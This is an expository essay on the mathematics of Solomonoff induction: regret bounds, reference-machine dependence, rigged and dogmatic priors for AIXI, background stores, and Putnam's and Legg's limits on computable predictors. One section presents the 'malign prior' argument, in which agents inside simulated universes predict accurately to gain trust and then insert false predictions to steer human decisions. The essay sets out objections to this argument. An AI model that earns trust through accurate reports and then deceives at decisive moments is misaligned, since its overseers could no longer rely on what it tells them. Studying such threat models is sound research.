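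When such a departure happens, a single prediction can account for almost all the error the bound allows. Chernov and colleagues prove this for a source that prints l zeros and then ones forever. The strings 1, 01, 001 and so on each put the first 1 in a different position. None is the beginning of another, so M's probabilities for them add up to at most one. A program can approximate these probabilities from below, and any such assignment gives l a probability of at most 2^(−K(l)), up to a constant factor, because a higher probability would yield a description of l shorter than K(l). M therefore loses at least K(l) bits, minus a constant, when the first 1 arrives. The complexity of the whole source, which bounds M's total loss, is also K(l) plus a constant, so M can lose only a little more on later predictions.

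### Bounds on future error

A total bound includes errors that have already happened, and an observer in the middle of a sequence cares only about those to come. Chernov and colleagues therefore bound the loss after a given past x of length l. For any computable source μ and any continuation, M's log loss on the continuation exceeds that of μ by at most

K(μ|x) + K(l)

bits, plus a constant. The first term is the length of the shortest program that outputs μ when it can read x.

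The proof constructs a predictor that copies M for l symbols and then averages all predictors with new weights, which favour those that are easy to describe given x. Anyone who knows l can write this predictor down, so its complexity is at most about K(l), and M dominates it with a corresponding weight. The term K(l) is again the information needed to specify a date, here the date at which the new weights start to apply.

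The gain can be very large. Suppose each observation is the same picture, with 512 × 512 pixels, 24 bits of colour per pixel and no regularities. Solomonoff's bound is then proportional to the picture's complexity, which is about 6.3 million bits. But anyone who has seen the picture once expects to see it again, and the new bound matches this expectation. Given the first picture, a very short program can describe the source, so the new bound is only a constant.

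The new bound is still on total error, however, and it doesn't settle a dispute about the next symbol. After a past of l zeros, one source might print zeros forever and another might switch to ones immediately. Both are easy to describe given the past, since a program for the switching source can count the zeros to find when to switch. The bound is therefore K(l) plus a constant for both, although they differ on the next symbol. M's actual loss is at most a constant if the zeros continue and about K(l) if they stop.

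A second theorem by the same group distinguishes these two cases. It requires a description of μ to work unchanged as the past grows longer, which prevents a program from inferring the date from the length of the data. It also replaces K(l) with the complexity of the past's randomness deficiency, log₂(M(x)/μ(x)), which is small if x is typical of what μ produces. The resulting bound is constant for the source that prints zeros forever and about K(l) for the source that switches. But the theorem holds for both sources, and an observer who wants to rely on the smaller bound has to assume that the zeros will continue.

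Even these guarantees weaken when the past is unusual for the source. For any computable μ that gives every string positive probability, Chernov and colleagues construct a computable sequence along which M's expected loss on the next symbol alone is at least about K(l)/3, which grows without limit. For instance, after a long run of zeros from a fair coin, M would have a large loss if the next symbol were a 1. Solomonoff's average bound still holds because such runs are rare.

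For independent draws from a fixed distribution, a statistician can usually guarantee an accuracy of about 1/√n after n observations. Chernov and colleagues say that M's universality rules out useful guarantees of this kind about the error at a particular step. This is because, for every n, the class of sources includes some that behave simply until step n and then change.

Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on the nth prediction for a computable sequence. The probability that M assigns to a wrong symbol is at most C × 2^(−K(n)), where C depends on the sequence but not on n. But if the sequence departs from a well-established pattern at step n, that probability is close to one, so C must be at least about 2^(K(n)), and the bound is then too large to limit the error at the disputed step.

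This gap matters to someone choosing a method for a finite task. Sterkenburg objects that the theory gives no guidance on which computable approximations to M do better in the short term. A defender can reply that M still makes a definite prediction in every dispute, but the reason to trust that prediction then has to come from M's prior weights.

### The argument that the universal prior is malign

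In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that agents inside some of M's programs could choose where M makes the errors that the bound permits. People who accept this argument call the prior malign, meaning its predictions could serve those agents at the expense of whoever relies on it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's later restatement, sets out the premises and several objections.

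M ignores how long a program runs, so even a short program can simulate an entire universe. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. He guesses that it would take about 16 bytes in total to specify the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a method for reading bits off the grid, and that 10 to 1,000 bytes is a reasonable range for universes with intelligent life.

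Some inhabitants would have goals and come to control much of their universe. They might discover that its laws are simple, infer that it has weight in M, and realise that people elsewhere could be using M to make decisions. If they controlled the cells the program takes its output from, they could write accurate predictions of what those people observe, so that the program kept its weight. They could then write a false prediction when it would bring about something they wanted. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use that might attract them, in which people ask a predictor what someone would write after a year's thought in a sealed room, and act on the answer.

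The last premise is that these programs have enough weight to matter. An honest program has to single out one sensor in one part of a universe, which may take many bits. The agents can work out which sensors feed important decisions and ignore the rest. Xu guesses that the agents would care about only one in a million to one in a billion of the universes they might try to predict. Concentrating on those universes would be worth about 20 to 30 bits, whereas A's advantage over B was only five bits.

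Xu argues that nobody has to write the departure into a program that predicts well and then misleads, because the agents decide on it themselves. Xu is replying to the natural objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts well, as A with an exception is longer than A. In comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano adds that the agents wouldn't even have to be likely to try, since acting with a probability of only 1% would mean a penalty of about 7 bits.

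None of this would violate a theorem. The mixture loses 5 bits when the agents' program misleads it, which is within the 25-bit bound, then drops that program and is correct from then on. Log loss doesn't measure the harm done by a decision based on the wrong prediction. The bound may also be far larger than 25 bits. Xu guesses that the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, and a true source of that complexity would have a regret bound of about 8 million bits.

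Michael Cohen, whose post the comments discuss, objects that the agents couldn't know how to affect their program's output. In a Turing machine with a separate output tape, the instructions for writing to that tape don't affect the simulated world, so its inhabitants can't observe them. If the machine had 80 such instructions with three options for each, the agents would face 3⁸⁰ equally likely possibilities. Intelligence and effort wouldn't help them choose, and Cohen sees no reason for sensible agents to use resources on a blind guess.

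Christiano answers that the honest programs face the same difficulty. In a universe that runs on the Game of Life, a hard drive's data would be an obscure pattern of moving cells, and a rule for reading it would need many extra instructions. Agents could write their message in many places that simpler rules would read. The message would only have to be easier to find than data from a camera whose builders never thought about output rules.

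Another objection, raised by the blogger nostalgebraist in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that M is uncomputable. Agents inside a computable program can't run M or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear how they could search for universes in which people use it. One reply to the post is that understanding a predictor well enough to influence it often takes much less computation than running it. That makes the agents' plan to influence M conceivable but doesn't show that it would work.

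If the objection succeeds, it might also apply to a computable substitute for M. Xu suggests that a prior which also penalises running time could reduce the agents' weight, since they need a long time to evolve and study other universes. He also notes that Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks. In a review beneath Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem extends beyond Solomonoff induction and could affect any sufficiently powerful reasoner that favours simple explanations and treats hypotheses as direct accounts of its own observations.

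Nobody has calculated the program lengths the argument depends on, and Xu's figures are guesses. The lengths also vary with the reference machine, and Xu points out that agents would do best to target people whose machine gives the agents' own universe an especially short program. One defence he considers is to choose the machine using very precise historical data, so that agents elsewhere would find it too hard to predict which version of the prior they had to influence.

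## How the choice of reference machine changes the predictions

The odds of 32 to 1 in the last section would reverse on a reference machine that swapped the lengths of the two programs. Defenders of the theory can reply with the invariance theorem, which limits the total effect of the choice of machine over long stretches of data but does not settle any particular prediction.

### The invariance theorem

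For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every object x,

where K_U and K_V are the Kolmogorov complexities measured on the two machines.

The proof needs only Solomonoff's 1964 definition of a universal machine, which is quoted in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025). A machine U is universal if, for every machine V, there is a string v such that U, given v followed by any program p, outputs whatever V outputs for p alone. Solomonoff called v the "translation instructions", and a programmer would call it an interpreter for V written in U's language.

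Let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then v followed by p is a program for x on U, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + l(v). V is also universal, so some string u makes V simulate U, which gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + l(u). We can take c to be the larger of l(v) and l(u).

The universal priors of the two machines are equally close. The regret bound for M implies that U's prior has at most l(v) bits more log loss than V's, and V's has at most l(u) bits more than U's. Their total log losses therefore differ by at most c bits on any data. If c is 500 bits and the data contain a million symbols, the average difference is at most 0.0005 bits per symbol.

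This guarantee depends on fixing the machines before the data. Sterkenburg points out that if someone picks the string before the two machines, the difference between its complexities on them can be "literally anything". For any string x, however complex on U, we can build a machine V that first reads one bit, then prints x if the bit is 0 and passes the rest of its input to U if it is 1. V is universal, x has complexity 1 on it, and every other string's complexity is at most one bit higher than on U. The invariance theorem still holds for U and V, but its constant is at least K_U(x) − 1, because U's interpreter for V has to contain x.

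In the example of the function seen at three points, changing the reference machine can reverse which function is favoured. Suppose the shortest program on U for the identity f₁ has 10 bits and the shortest for the cubic f₂ has 50. The odds are then about a trillion to one in favour of f₁. On a machine that has a one-bit program for f₂, the program for f₁ takes 11 bits, and the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of f₂.

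Invariance also doesn't fix individual values of K. Bauwens and colleagues note that, for one version of complexity, some universal machines give every object an even complexity and others give every object an odd one. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a stronger result, that a universal prior can distribute its probability in any way among strings of any given finite length.

### A universal prior that favours a chosen continuation

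Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a lemma that makes it easy to construct a universal prior with a chosen bias. If ξ is a universal mixture and ρ is any semicomputable semimeasure, then aξ + bρ is also a universal mixture for all rational a > 0 and b ≥ 0 with a + b ≤ 1.

This follows because ξ is a weighted average of all semicomputable semimeasures, and ρ is one of them. The new mixture multiplies every old weight by a and then adds b to the weight of ρ. Every weight remains positive, and their sum is still at most one.

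Now suppose the data are 4, 4, 8, 8, 11, 11, 0, and a designer wants the next prediction to be 9. Let ρ be the predictor that gives probability one to these seven numbers, then 9, then zeros forever. A short program computes it. The rigged prior is

M′ = 0.001 M + 0.999 ρ.

By the lemma, M′ is universal. It gives every string at least a thousandth of the probability M gives it, so its regret against M is at most log₂ 1000, or 9.97 bits, on any data. All the theorems about M hold for M′ with slightly larger constants. For instance, Solomonoff's bound on total squared error rises by ½ ln 1000, or about 3.5.

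Yet M′ predicts 9 with near certainty. It assigns a probability of at least 0.999 to the seven numbers followed by 9, and at most one to the seven numbers alone, so the probability of 9 given the seven numbers is at least 0.999. In practice it is much closer to one, because ρ predicted all seven numbers perfectly and M did not. Suppose M gave the seven numbers a combined probability of 2⁻³⁰, roughly what uniform guessing would give, and now gives a 90% probability to 0 as the eighth number. If the eighth number is 0, the losses are as follows.

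| | M | M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to 0 | 0.9 | about 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Loss on the first seven numbers | 30 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Loss on the eighth number | 0.15 bits | 40.12 bits |
| Total loss | 30.15 bits | 40.12 bits |

The regret is 9.97 bits, equal to the bound. M′ can lose 40 bits more than M on one number because it lost 30 fewer on the earlier ones. From the ninth number on, ρ has no weight left, so M′ predicts exactly as M does.

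This designer wrote the training data into the prior, but a similar construction requires knowing only the data's length, n. Let ρ copy M for the first n symbols and then predict only zeros. This ρ is still a semicomputable semimeasure, so the new M′ is universal. M and ρ make identical predictions for the first n symbols, so ρ still has 99.9% of the weight after them. M′ therefore predicts 0 at step n + 1 with a probability of at least 0.999, whatever the first n symbols were.

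If the machines are fixed in advance, M and M′ become alike in one sense. Sterkenburg notes that the t-th roots of the probabilities that two universal priors give to a sequence of length t converge. When t is 1,000, a factor of 1,000 between the two probabilities shrinks to 1.007. But this measures the average similarity per symbol, and the symbol at step n + 1 may be the only one that matters.

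### Why agents suffer more than predictors

An agent that chooses its actions by a universal prior can do much worse. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI's prior is a universal mixture over all computable environments. An environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards between 0 and 1. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history.

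One of Leike and Hutter's priors makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and counts only the rewards from its first m steps, which are its lifetime. On the reference machine for this prior, the first m bits of every program form a mask. At each step, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one if the mask has a 1 there, then runs the rest of the program on the result. The mask bits are random, so the environment receives fair coin flips no matter what the agent does. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, so all are optimal. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The result also fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

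Their dogmatic prior does more damage. It mixes the usual mixture ξ with an environment ν, which can be built for any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. ν behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The prior is ½ν + (ε/2)ξ for some small ε. While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same observations, so no experience can change their relative weight. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that any deviation leads to permanent zero reward. It values a deviation at 0.0099 at most, so it keeps following π as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so.

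Dogmatic priors also undermine Legg-Hutter intelligence as a definition of what makes an agent good. This measure, named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is a policy's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when its own prior and the measure use the same reference machine. If AIXI uses a dogmatic prior and the measure uses an ordinary one, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For some choices of the measure's reference machine, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

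Under the other definition, a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal for any universal prior, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. If another policy does better than π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that produces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as π does and 0 forever to any other. The other policy does worse than π there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

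Prediction suffers less than action because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. M′ makes one terrible prediction, observes the outcome and drops ρ. The dogmatic agent never takes the action that would show ν to be wrong, so it keeps its false belief. AIXI does learn to predict the results of its own policy, but not the results of actions it avoids. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, each correctly predicted bit earns a reward of 1, and a dogmatic prior enforces a policy that gets every third bit right. The agent averages 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat doesn't affect its choices and it predicts well.

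Forcing an agent to explore can remove its dependence on the reference machine in the long run. Leike and Hutter describe one such agent, designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance converges to the optimum in every computable environment. It does this by taking actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

The predictor has an advantage only while it keeps receiving outcomes. If a learner stops updating before step n + 1 and then has to act on its prediction, the regret bound protects it no better than it protects the agent.

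### Searches for a natural machine

Most people would call the machines behind these examples contrived. If a definition of "natural" excluded them and left only machines that make roughly the same predictions, the problem would largely disappear.

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a single machine in a non-arbitrary way, but he expected complexities measured on reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That would be accurate enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*. Levin wanted more precision, pointing out that complexity often appears in an exponent, where an acceptable constant is a few tens of bits at most. For example, a 20-bit difference changes a prior probability by a factor of about a million. In 1977 he constructed a specific machine and guessed that some version of it would bring the constants down to several tens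 of bits.

According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody seems to have used Levin's machine for any practical or theoretical purpose since. John Tromp later wrote a universal machine in combinatory logic, a minimal programming language, in only 425 bits. Even so, one of the basic inequalities about the complexity of pairs holds on his machine with a constant of 1,876 bits. Bauwens and colleagues estimate from the size of old interpreters that the constants between ordinary programming languages are about 10,000 to 100,000 bits. Even 425 bits corresponds to a factor of 2⁴²⁵, or about 10¹²⁸.

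Bauwens and colleagues also ask whether a stricter definition would narrow the choice. Kolmogorov required only that a machine be optimal, meaning that its complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Solomonoff's requirement, that the machine imitate every other machine after a fixed prefix, excludes some optimal machines but none of their complexity functions, at least for plain complexity, where programs need not mark their own end. For large enough d, no shortest program on an optimal machine starts with d zeros, since the zeros would make the program compressible. One can therefore reassign all inputs that start with d zeros to a universal machine. The resulting machine meets Solomonoff's requirement and has exactly the same complexities as the original.

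Small constants don't show that a machine is natural either. Bauwens and colleagues show how to build an optimal machine on which each of about a hundred chosen operations, such as swapping the two members of a pair, adds at most 10 bits to an object's complexity. They only need to reserve a 10-bit code for each operation. They speculate that large language models could supply prior probabilities instead, but people would then have to agree on a model and its training data.

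Markus Müller tried to find a way to weight universal machines without relying on anyone's judgement. As Leike and Hutter describe his 2010 paper, he took the probability that one machine simulates another, which is higher when the interpreter is shorter, and looked for a stationary distribution, a set of weights that another round of simulation leaves unchanged. This would have given more weight to machines that are easy to simulate from many others, but no such distribution exists.

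Another approach is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine have short interpreters for each other. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the standard machine. Their figures suggest that the test is also too weak. The dogmatic machine can run the standard machine's programs with ⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The standard machine's interpreter for the dogmatic machine needs little more than descriptions of the standard machine, π and ε, so it is short if π is a simple policy like doing nothing. The prior that predicts 0 after n symbols also passes when n has a short description. The test excludes machines with a lot of arbitrary information built in, but a simple rule can be enough to ruin one prediction.

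Young's Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction, published in August 2026, starts with a prior over machines. After each sequence in a training set, the method multiplies every machine's weight by the probability the machine gave to that sequence. Young proves that the total excess loss, relative to the machine that generated the data, is at most the negative logarithm of that machine's starting weight. With a starting weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ and 10,000 documents, the average excess is at most 0.005 bits per document. The method also treats a dataset as an unordered collection, which suits machine learning better than treating it as one long string whose order might carry information.

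Using a mixture of machines does not remove the arbitrary choice, because somebody has to set the starting weights. Young says the method depends on these weights in the same way that ordinary Solomonoff induction depends on the machine. Training data do not always reduce this dependence. Suppose every training document has at most n symbols, and the mixture includes one machine with the prior M and another whose prior copies M for n symbols and then predicts 0. Both machines predict every training document equally well, so training never changes the odds between them.

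Defenders of universal induction also propose keeping the same machine and putting background knowledge before the data. With background text y, the probability of new data x becomes M(yx)/M(y). If y is long and varied, an ordinary machine can make its mistakes there, before the predictions that matter. But the regret bound doesn't guarantee that the mistakes will come early. If n is the combined length of the background and the training data, the rigged prior agrees with M on all of it and then predicts 0. The proposal works best when whoever chooses the machine doesn't know where the background will end.

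### Giving the machine what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues make the strongest reply to the problem. Their reply builds on their preference for methods accessible from the information a learner already has, which they call the learner's vantage point.

The length of the shortest pointer to something measures how inaccessible it is, and that length depends on what the reader already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is a pointer to itself. A compressed file is shorter, if the reader can decompress it. A web address is shorter still, if the reader has an internet connection, and the title alone is enough for a reader who has memorised the play. Adding more material doesn't always improve access. Borges's imaginary Library of Babel contains every possible 410-page book, so directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book itself.

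To make this precise, they add a second input tape to the machine U. The tape holds background information q, an endless string that the programs of M^q can read and that might be a snapshot of the World Wide Web. If q contains an interpreter for another language, a program needs to include only the interpreter's address, not the interpreter itself. With 10¹⁵ bits of background information, a simple code for the address takes about 100 bits, whereas Bauwens and colleagues estimate that the interpreter takes 10,000 or more. People who disagree about programming languages can therefore include interpreters for all of them in q.

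Their main theorem, introduced earlier in words, compares M^q with any predictor whose code is p. Write M^pq for the prior whose programs can read both p and q, and define the information that p has about x beyond q as

I(p : x | q) = log₂(M^pq(x) / M^q(x)).

On any data x, the regret of M^q against the predictor is then at most

I(p : x | q) − I(q : x | p) + c,

where c depends on U but not on p, q or x.

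The proof starts, as before, from the fact that M^p loses at most a constant more than the predictor itself. The regret is therefore at most log₂(M^p(x)/M^q(x)) plus a constant. The rest is arithmetic, because

log₂(M^p / M^q) = log₂(M^pq / M^q) − log₂(M^pq / M^p),

and the two terms on the right are I(p : x | q) and I(q : x | p). The second can't fall below zero by more than a constant, and dropping it gives the simpler bound from before.

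Keeping that term shows how much a rich store helps. Suppose p contains 300 bits of information about the data that q lacks, and q contains 1,000 bits that p lacks. The bound is then 300 − 1,000 = −700 bits, so M^q beats the predictor by at least 700 bits, apart from the constant.

The paper's fifth theorem is the exact form of the result that no short program can create information about the data. Let r be a program that reads q and random bits, and writes the code p of a predictor. The theorem treats p as an endless string, so r has to keep writing. For any fixed data x, the average of 2^I(p : x | q) over the random bits is at most 2^(l(r) + c).

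The proof uses M^q's own random programs. With probability 2⁻ˡ⁽ʳ⁾, up to a constant factor, such a program begins by running r to produce a p, and then predicts with access to both p and q. M^q(x) is therefore at least about 2⁻ˡ⁽ʳ⁾ times the average of M^pq(x), and dividing by M^q(x) gives the bound. A positive quantity is rarely far above its average, so the chance that r produces a predictor with more than l(r) + c + 20 bits of information about x is at most one in a million. r has no limit on running time, so it can test billions of candidates against old data before choosing one. A longer r can improve the result by at most its extra length, and only if it already contains information about x.

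This explains part of the preference for f₁ over f₂. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that a learner that is easy to write can settle on f₁ after a single example, f(4) = 4. A learner could pick out f₂ before seeing all three examples only if someone had written equivalent information into it.

But their theorem does not exclude rigged priors. If M^q and any ρ are mixed in the proportions 0.001 and 0.999, the result loses at most 9.97 bits more than M^q on any data, so it satisfies the same theorem with c larger by 10 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues say that a suitable choice of U makes all their constants small, but 10 bits already counts as small in this field. The store doesn't remove the problem either, because the prior that predicts 0 after n symbols needs no hidden information. They do reduce the large constants between ordinary languages to the number of bits needed for an address, and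 they replace an arbitrary choice of language with a question about what a learner has access to. A few arbitrary bits remain, and these can decide a close comparison like the one between the 20-bit and 25-bit programs.

### Which store belongs to an untrained network

The store has a fairly clear meaning for a person or a program with a command line. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an AI program that interacts with the world through a command shell. Its store includes its own code, the attached disks and whatever it can fetch over the network. An untrained neural network can't fetch anything, but they suggest that its store might consist of common computing primitives. When a trained network is trained further, they suggest that the store might include the earlier training data or the resulting weights.

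Before training, a network consists of an architecture, a training algorithm and random initial weights. By the fifth theorem, the random weights are very unlikely to hold much information about any fixed data, but the architecture and the algorithm may hold a good deal. For example, an engineer who designs an image network to treat all parts of a picture alike has put knowledge about pictures into its code.

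One could instead use the engineer's own store, with all the papers, software and datasets within reach. If a short program could produce the network's code from that store, the code is unlikely to hold much further information about the data. The theorem then implies that the network can't do much better than M^q, which is a useful limit. The limit is looser with a smaller store that contains only basic operations, because the network's code may hold a lot of information that q lacks. However, the engineer's store describes what the engineer knows rather than what the network can use.

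In either case the inequality only limits how much more M^q can lose than the network, which gives a lower bound on the network's loss. Suppose M^q would lose 5,000 bits on some data and the network's code holds 100 bits of information about them beyond q. The network must then lose at least about 4,900 bits, but it could lose 50,000, because the theorem sets no upper limit and holds even for a network that learns nothing. To conclude that a network generalises well, one would need a separate result showing that its loss is close to that of M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this distinction. They recommend M^q as a baseline for understanding real systems and treat its resemblance to trained networks as an empirical question.

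That evidence faces an objection from Sterkenburg. For any computable learning method, someone can design a universal machine that, within given limits on time and program length, emulates only that method. Every computable method therefore approximates some universal prior, so describing a neural network this way doesn't distinguish it from the others. Sven Neth has argued that this also weakens the appeal to long-run agreement, since computable approximations to different universal priors need not converge on the same predictions. Comparing a network to a universal prior is informative only if researchers fix U and q before they examine the network, whether they choose a standard language or try to work out which machine a transformer implicitly uses.

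The choice of store matters less for M^q than for any network, because M^q has unlimited computation. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that much of today's machine-learning code adds nothing, strictly speaking, to what was available in 1960, because people worked it out by mathematical reasoning and from old datasets. They suggest that even Plato might have discovered the transformer if he had infinite computation to search for good predictors, though they leave open how much of its design is historical accident. M^q benefits from everything its store implies, whereas a network benefits only from what its designers have already worked out and built in, and what its training algorithm can find in the time it has.

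## Why no computable learner keeps the guarantee

No program can compute M exactly, however long it runs, but a network has to produce an answer. An argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1963 implies that no computable predictor can have M's constant regret bound, because for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it never learns.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted rules for calculating how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. As Sterkenburg recounts in the thesis, Carnap believed that one could calculate the probability of a given prediction from given observations, though he did not believe that a machine could invent scientific theories. Putnam required such a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both conditions.

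Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof, which uses any computable predictor to build an infinite sequence of bits. Each step runs the predictor on the bits so far and adds whichever bit it makes less likely, or 0 if both are equally likely.

The procedure only runs the predictor and compares numbers, so a program can carry it out and the sequence is computable. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per symbol. A rival that contains the sequence's program loses nothing, which means that the regret after n symbols is at least n bits. (Some predictors supply their probabilities only to a chosen accuracy, and a comparison with exactly 1/2 might then never finish. An accuracy of 0.01 is enough, because the correct bit then never gets more than 0.51.)

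A simple predictor counts frequencies. After n bits, k of them ones, it gives probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1. Its predictions are the same as those of a uniform mixture over all coin biases.

| Data so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
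| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

The result is 010101…, the sequence that the toy machine with four modes learned with a total loss of 3.85 bits. The counting predictor loses 7.13 bits on the first six symbols and about 1,005 on the first thousand.

Adding the missing pattern to the predictor doesn't help for long. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to the counting predictor and to the program that prints 010101…. The mixture gives a probability of 1/4 that the first bit is 1, so the procedure writes a 1, which eliminates the alternating program. Only the counting predictor remains, and the procedure continues to 10010101…. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every computable predictor can have infinite regret against another that takes about the same time to run. They add that a mixture of many such predictors is far slower and can still have infinite regret against a new one.

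### A prior that escapes the argument and predictions that don't

Levin's semimeasures avoid the argument by allowing programs that stop producing output. The same approach works for ordinary functions. Suppose one program could run every function on a list h₁, h₂, h₃, … of all the computable functions that always give an answer. Then d(i) = hᵢ(i) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list, so no such list exists. A list that also includes functions which run forever on some inputs does exist, and the argument doesn't rule it out because hᵢ(i) may have no value. Similarly, the class of semicomputable semimeasures contains a member, M, that dominates all the others.

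This workaround succeeds for M's values but not for its predictions, which are ratios of those values. For example, when we use a search on the toy machine to predict what follows 010, it finds the copying mode first, then the three-bit loop, then the two-bit loop. The estimated probability of a 1 moves from 1/2 down to 2/5 and then up to 2/3. On a universal machine, the search may always find another program, and we can't tell whether the current estimate is too high or too low. M's predictions are only limit-computable, meaning that a computation converges to the right value but we never learn how close it is.

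Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate these predictions from below, that is, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. If one could, we could use it to build a computable sequence on which M fails to converge. We add ones until the program's estimate of the probability of another 1 passes 1/2, then add a 0, and repeat. The estimate always passes 1/2 eventually, because M converges on any sequence that continues with ones forever. The true probability of a 1 is then also above 1/2, so each 0 has a probability below 1/2. The sequence contains infinitely many 0s, which contradicts M's convergence on every computable sequence.

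Admitting all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods doesn't help, because no limit-computable predictor is universal for that class either. Putnam's original argument applies again, this time to programs that can look up which other programs halt. Sterkenburg notes that the two proofs together rule out this approach at every higher level of the hierarchy of uncomputable functions.

Suppose a forecaster spends an hour before each prediction searching for programs that fit the data, then announces its current estimate. This procedure is a computable predictor, so it fails on some computable sequence. No program that the search has time to run can print that sequence, because the forecaster would then learn to predict it. But a program with slightly more time can print it by repeating the forecaster's search and writing the bit the forecaster rates less likely. The forecaster could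 avoid this failure only with a stopping rule that no program can compute, and Sterkenburg points out that M would then no longer be within reach of an effective method.

If a defender of M gives up on computability and values M only because it converges for every computable source, Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer it to a plain mixture over all computable probability measures. That mixture is also uncomputable, but it converges for the same sources and loses no probability to programs that stop producing output.

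### Powerful predictors have to be complex

The sequence that defeats a predictor is about as simple as the predictor, since its program consists of the predictor's code and a few more instructions. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, used this observation to derive a limit on general-purpose prediction. Legg's predictors have unlimited time and data, and they predict a definite next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors on it.

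A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least n minus a constant. A simpler predictor would fail on some sequence about as complex as itself, and that sequence would be among those of complexity up to n.

Legg also shows how to build a predictor that comes close to this limit. It stores h, the number of programs of n bits or fewer that keep printing forever. For each prediction, it runs all programs of that length in parallel until h of them have printed enough symbols, then uses the output of the first one that matches the data to predict the next symbol. Without h, it could not tell when to stop waiting for programs that have stopped printing. Storing h takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits, so the simplest predictor for all sequences of complexity up to 1,000 needs between 1,000 and 1,021 bits, apart from constants.

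A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however complex its beginning. But for every n, Legg constructs a sequence with complexity of about n that no predictor with complexity much below n can learn. More data would not help, because the simpler predictors lack information that the sequence doesn't reveal. This limit on simple predictors also holds for measures of complexity that count running time.

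For a neural network, the predictor in these theorems is the architecture together with the training algorithm and initial weights. The trained weights do not count separately because they come from the data. The theorems therefore rule out a short learning algorithm that learns every sequence up to a complexity far above its own. They imply much less about how well a learner will predict ordinary data. The sequence it fails to learn comes from a program that contains the learner's code and outputs the opposite of each prediction, and few natural sources are likely to work like that.

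### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of universal induction have a reply to the choice of reference machine and another to uncomputability. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they cannot use both. The argument has five steps:

1. Different reference machines give different predictions. The usual reply is that the differences disappear with enough data. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem their probabilities for all future events converge with probability one.
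2. Nobody can compute a universal prior. The usual reply is that people can use computable approximations, for instance by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time.
3. A usable approximation has to be a computable probability measure. If it weren't computable, nobody could act on it, and if its probabilities did not add up, someone who followed it would accept a set of bets that lose money whatever happens.
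4. By Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure gives some computable sequence a probability of zero. Each bit of the diagonal sequence has a probability of at most 1/2, so n of them together have at most 2⁻ⁿ.
5. Two approximations can exclude different sequences. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem then doesn't apply, and nothing guarantees that they will ever agree.

Relying on convergence therefore means accepting a prior that nobody can compute, because computable approximations are not guaranteed to converge. These approximations may differ because they start from different machines or because they approximate the same machine in different ways, so agreeing on a natural machine would not restore the guarantee.

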